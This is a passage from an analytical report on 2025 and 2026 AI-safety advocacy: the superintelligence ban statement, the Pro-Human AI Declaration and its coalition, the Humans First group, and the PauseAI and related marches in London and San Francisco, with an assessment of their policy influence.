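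Of the seven attempts, only the European campaign had the advantage of a bill that legislators were bound to vote on. Its organisers could propose new wording for a particular article and count the votes, whereas signatories of a general declaration have to hope that somebody will turn it into law.

### One demand in 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement of about 30 words. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported it. Hundreds of public figures signed, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, Semafor reported. Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates were also among the first to sign.

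The new statement answered some objections to the 2023 letter. It had no six-month deadline, which had looked arbitrary, and no long explanation of what might go wrong, so people could sign for their own reasons. It also did not ask companies to stop improving their existing products, which may have helped attract signatories who would never have supported a general pause. But the statement left open what counts as superintelligence, so a developer could say that its next model fell short.

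### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute prepared its next text with other organisations. It brought the participants together and helped them draft it, according to Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*. They worked on the text at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), which reprints the opening of a report by The Verge, describes a meeting of about 90 people, none of whom knew who else was invited until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside trade unionists. The group also included supporters of Donald Trump and progressives who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The Verge puts the meeting in early January 2026, but the text that came out of it is dated 26 to 28 January.

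Secrecy probably helped, because guests who had seen the list in advance might have refused to come or faced pressure from supporters to stay away. It also meant that members of these organisations could not discuss the text before their leaders agreed to it. When a union has to campaign for a principle, its members may want to reopen the question.

The organisers deliberately kept industry out. The institute had included industry in January 2017, when Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took part in its conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*.

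The texts from the two meetings differ in ways that fit her complaint. The 2017 principles would allow AI systems that improve or copy themselves, under strict safety measures, while the 2026 declaration rules out designing systems that can do either on their own. The 2026 declaration also includes criminal penalties for executives, which Musk and Hassabis would probably not have signed willingly, and the 2017 text has nothing similar. But leaving out the companies is not the only possible explanation, because AI and the institute's own views had both changed enormously in nine years.

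The Future of Life Institute remained the coalition's most influential member, exercising the kind of informal leadership Freeman describes. It chose the guests for the New Orleans gathering, and a version of the text in its *Keep The Future Human* (2026) credits the preamble to the institute alone. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes the gathering as a ratification but gives no voting rule. In 2017, by contrast, the institute kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

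### What the Declaration's signatories agreed to

The published declaration has 33 principles, although TAG24 counted 34. One of them repeats the institute's demand of October 2025 almost word for word, with the same two conditions, so the institute had packaged its single demand with 32 others. In the worked example, packaging X with Y loses every group that objects to X, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch in March 2026, and by late November the signing page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals.

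The ban may not have bothered them. In a poll on the same page, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. But the organisers published the poll, and people find it easy to agree with a principle when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

Signing also committed them to very little. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. A legislature could enact a few of these, such as labelling AI-generated content or refusing to grant AI systems legal personhood. Others are much vaguer, such as sharing prosperity broadly or using AI to solve real problems. Hardly anyone would oppose those two, and a company could claim to be doing both already.

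Mustafa Suleyman's signature shows how loosely people can read the declaration. In November 2025 he announced a team at Microsoft to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may see no contradiction, because he says he wants to build only systems that people can control, but another signatory could reasonably think the declaration forbids his team's work. The organisers kept companies from weakening the wording by excluding industry from the meeting, but an executive could still sign afterwards and interpret the words for himself.

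The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which works on technology for the union federation, was more open about joining without agreeing to everything. It added a statement that supported the spirit of the declaration and listed eight policies of its own. These policies, which show what the unions would campaign for, include stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. The statement also urged people not to accept AI adoption as inevitable.

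The supplement also draws attention to omissions in the main text, where none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, copyright or the effect of data centres on their neighbours. These are central concerns for AI ethics researchers, artists and residents. Discrimination would have been an obvious source of argument between Bannon's allies and the progressives, so leaving it out may have helped bring them together. Some critics of the AI safety camp signed anyway. The endorsers Hardin names include Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who had complained in 2023 that warnings about extinction distracted people from present harms.

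Signatories have since presented the declaration differently to their own audiences. The progressive campaign group Ekō has a petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, that seeks a million signatures for the declaration's supporters to deliver to politicians and company executives. In it, Ekō accuses billionaires such as Musk and Sam Altman of getting into government to keep AI unregulated. The peace groups that Hathaway and Meyer studied also changed their message for their own supporters. Ekō's form mentions only the declaration's five headings, so people who sign it agree to even less than the organisations have.

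### Humans First

Another group tried to unite left and right in one organisation, but the attempt ended within weeks. In March 2026 dozens of people met in a New York church hall under the name Humans First. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, represented the right. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Humans First announced a month later that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by the Trump supporter Amy Kremer.

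Kremer said the original idea was good in theory but could not have worked, because the left and the right speak and organise too differently. Her explanation fits the comparison between forms quite well. Allen, who had also been in New Orleans, was surprised at first by the ideological range in the room, but he said people there quickly agreed on core safety concerns. He could agree on a text with progressives there without sharing an office, a budget or a style of campaigning.

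However, the case is weaker than it looks. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy, and some of Trump's allies accused it of being a front for those donors. Kremer denied this, saying the group had become independent before she joined and had taken none of the money. A conservative group also had better access to a Republican White House in 2026, so its backers had a practical reason to change course even if the members were getting on well.

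In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. This demand is more precise than most of the declaration's principles. A conservative group could make it in language that Republicans liked, while unions and progressives pressed for other things elsewhere. If Leicht is right to favour specialised groups, this approach should work better than a mixed organisation, though nobody has yet shown that the letter changed the president's policy.

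### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

In September 2026, some of the declaration's supporters set up a lasting body. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes it as an alliance across technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building.

The coalition's five co-founders are Tomicah Tillemann, its chief executive; Lara Galinsky, its executive director; Frank McCourt of Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute and Ergo Impact hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and Omidyar, a philanthropic organisation, hold the other two, so the founders' organisations can outvote them.

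The Pro-Human AI Coalition divides its work into five streams:

- **Policy.** Members will coordinate their efforts at state, federal and international level.
- **Technology.** They want to design AI systems that are safe, open and fair.
- **Middle powers.** They plan to work with countries other than the US and China.
- **Messages.** They will develop campaigns that move people from concern to action.
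- **Markets.** They hope to create demand and incentives for better AI.

Members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, AI Safety Asia and a governance group at the University of Oxford. Many of these are research and policy organisations, better suited to technical work than to street protest. The Atlantic Council, for example, can advise a foreign ministry on AI but has no large membership to bring to a march.

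None of the five streams specifies a law that the coalition wants passed or a decision it wants from a company. There is no sign yet of joint action beyond the coalition's founding. That is unsurprising for a body only two months old, and organisations that share policy staff may well agree on a bill later. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether the coalition has brought its members closer together or only given them another shared name.

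Project Liberty has also developed its own social networking technology, so it might benefit if, for example, AI companies had to let users move their data elsewhere.

### The London marches

London's AI protests have grown quickly from a small base, though headcounts alone explain little. About 20 people joined a PauseAI protest outside a government department in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, with about 300 people at the peak. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*, Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came only to the discussion afterwards.

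The organisers deliberately kept their campaigns separate. PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and a demand about the most advanced systems, while Pull the Plug asked for binding citizens' assemblies. This meant giving up the single message that had impressed politicians in the Belgian experiment, but neither group had to endorse the other's demand, and people who wanted to join PauseAI afterwards could see what it stood for.

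The joint march reached people whom safety groups usually don't. Marchers often mentioned data centres and their water use. The environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the event and coordinated protests against data centres elsewhere in Britain that weekend. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they feared that AI would take their work. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer also found that marchers hadn't been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that many were new to AI policy.

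After the march, participants discussed their fears in small groups, and the organisers welcomed disagreement. Van Dyke and Amos's work on bridge builders suggests that these discussions could matter more in the long run than the march. For example, a designer who spent an hour talking to a safety researcher can contact that researcher before the next campaign.

PauseAI UK marched again in November. Yeni Şafak put the turnout at "hundreds". The three marchers it quoted on why they came all talked about superintelligence or extinction, and none mentioned art or the environment. Three people can't represent a crowd, but the contrast with February is what one would expect if most of the November marchers were PauseAI UK's own supporters.

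Pull The Plug called its own march for 5 December, starting outside the BBC. Its invitation covers surveillance, copyright, public services and environmental damage, but doesn't mention extinction. Supporters can sign up to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The coalition comes mostly from the left and from existing campaigns. A conservative worried about superintelligence would probably feel more comfortable on PauseAI's march.

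Neither the invitation nor the report of the November march gives a reason for the separate events. They need not mean the groups quarrelled, since two groups with different demands might easily prefer different dates and speakers. It would be more worrying if they refused to march together when something important was at stake, such as a vote in Parliament on an AI bill.

The separate marches don't show, even roughly, whether cooperation brings out more people, because "hundreds" is too vague a figure for PauseAI UK's November turnout. A turnout of 150 would make the February partnership look much more valuable than a turnout of 600 would. Even with an exact count, the comparison would be unfair to the February march, because PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply after the AI incidents of the summer and autumn.

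### San Francisco

The San Francisco march of March 2026 had a narrower demand and a more uniform crowd. The group Stop the AI Race led nearly 200 people from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Futurism reported. The marchers included former tech workers, researchers, and members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, which urges people to stop using ChatGPT. They wanted each company's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing development. Michaël Trazzi, an organiser, said they were concerned that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself might lead to human extinction.

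Members of several groups joined the San Francisco march, but one organiser set its only demand. This avoided the mixture of messages at the London march, but probably also made the march less attractive to illustrators and people worried about AI's water use. London drew about 100 more people, which doesn't prove that the broader approach is better, because London is much larger than San Francisco and a march there would probably draw a different crowd whatever its demand.

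Some of the San Francisco marchers had worked in the industry and might know people inside the buildings, an advantage that most of the London marchers lacked. Anthropic's managers would find it harder to ignore 200 former colleagues and possible recruits than 200 strangers.

### What officials and companies have done

AI campaigns have gained signatories much faster than they have produced laws. The number of organisations backing the declaration rose from about 40 to 313 in less than nine months, but no legislature is known to have passed a law because of it. The superintelligence statement has a slightly stronger claim to influence, since legislators in London and Washington, who almost certainly knew of it, have since proposed bans. However, ControlAI had also been lobbying for a ban, and the bans are still only proposals.

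The nearest thing to official action by a member of these coalitions came in March 2026, when Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. It was a modest step that may help people hurt by a chatbot but doesn't require any company to change its product. The two sides had presumably arranged it before the declaration, since it came only days afterwards.

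The institute has also advertised directly to voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, in a campaign costing up to $8 million. A legislator from one of those states may take a declaration more seriously if constituents mention it. But advertisements cannot provide the text of a bill, and a legislator who agrees with all 33 principles would still have to decide which one to work on first.

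Campaigners won their clearest victories when officials were already considering a specific text. European groups sought changes to the AI Act, and the groups behind the 99 to 1 Senate vote sought to remove a clause. The declaration's supporters could try the same approach by choosing a pending bill that matches one of their principles, such as labels or tests before release, and asking each of the 313 organisations to lobby for it. The number that agreed would measure the coalition's strength much better than the signature count does.
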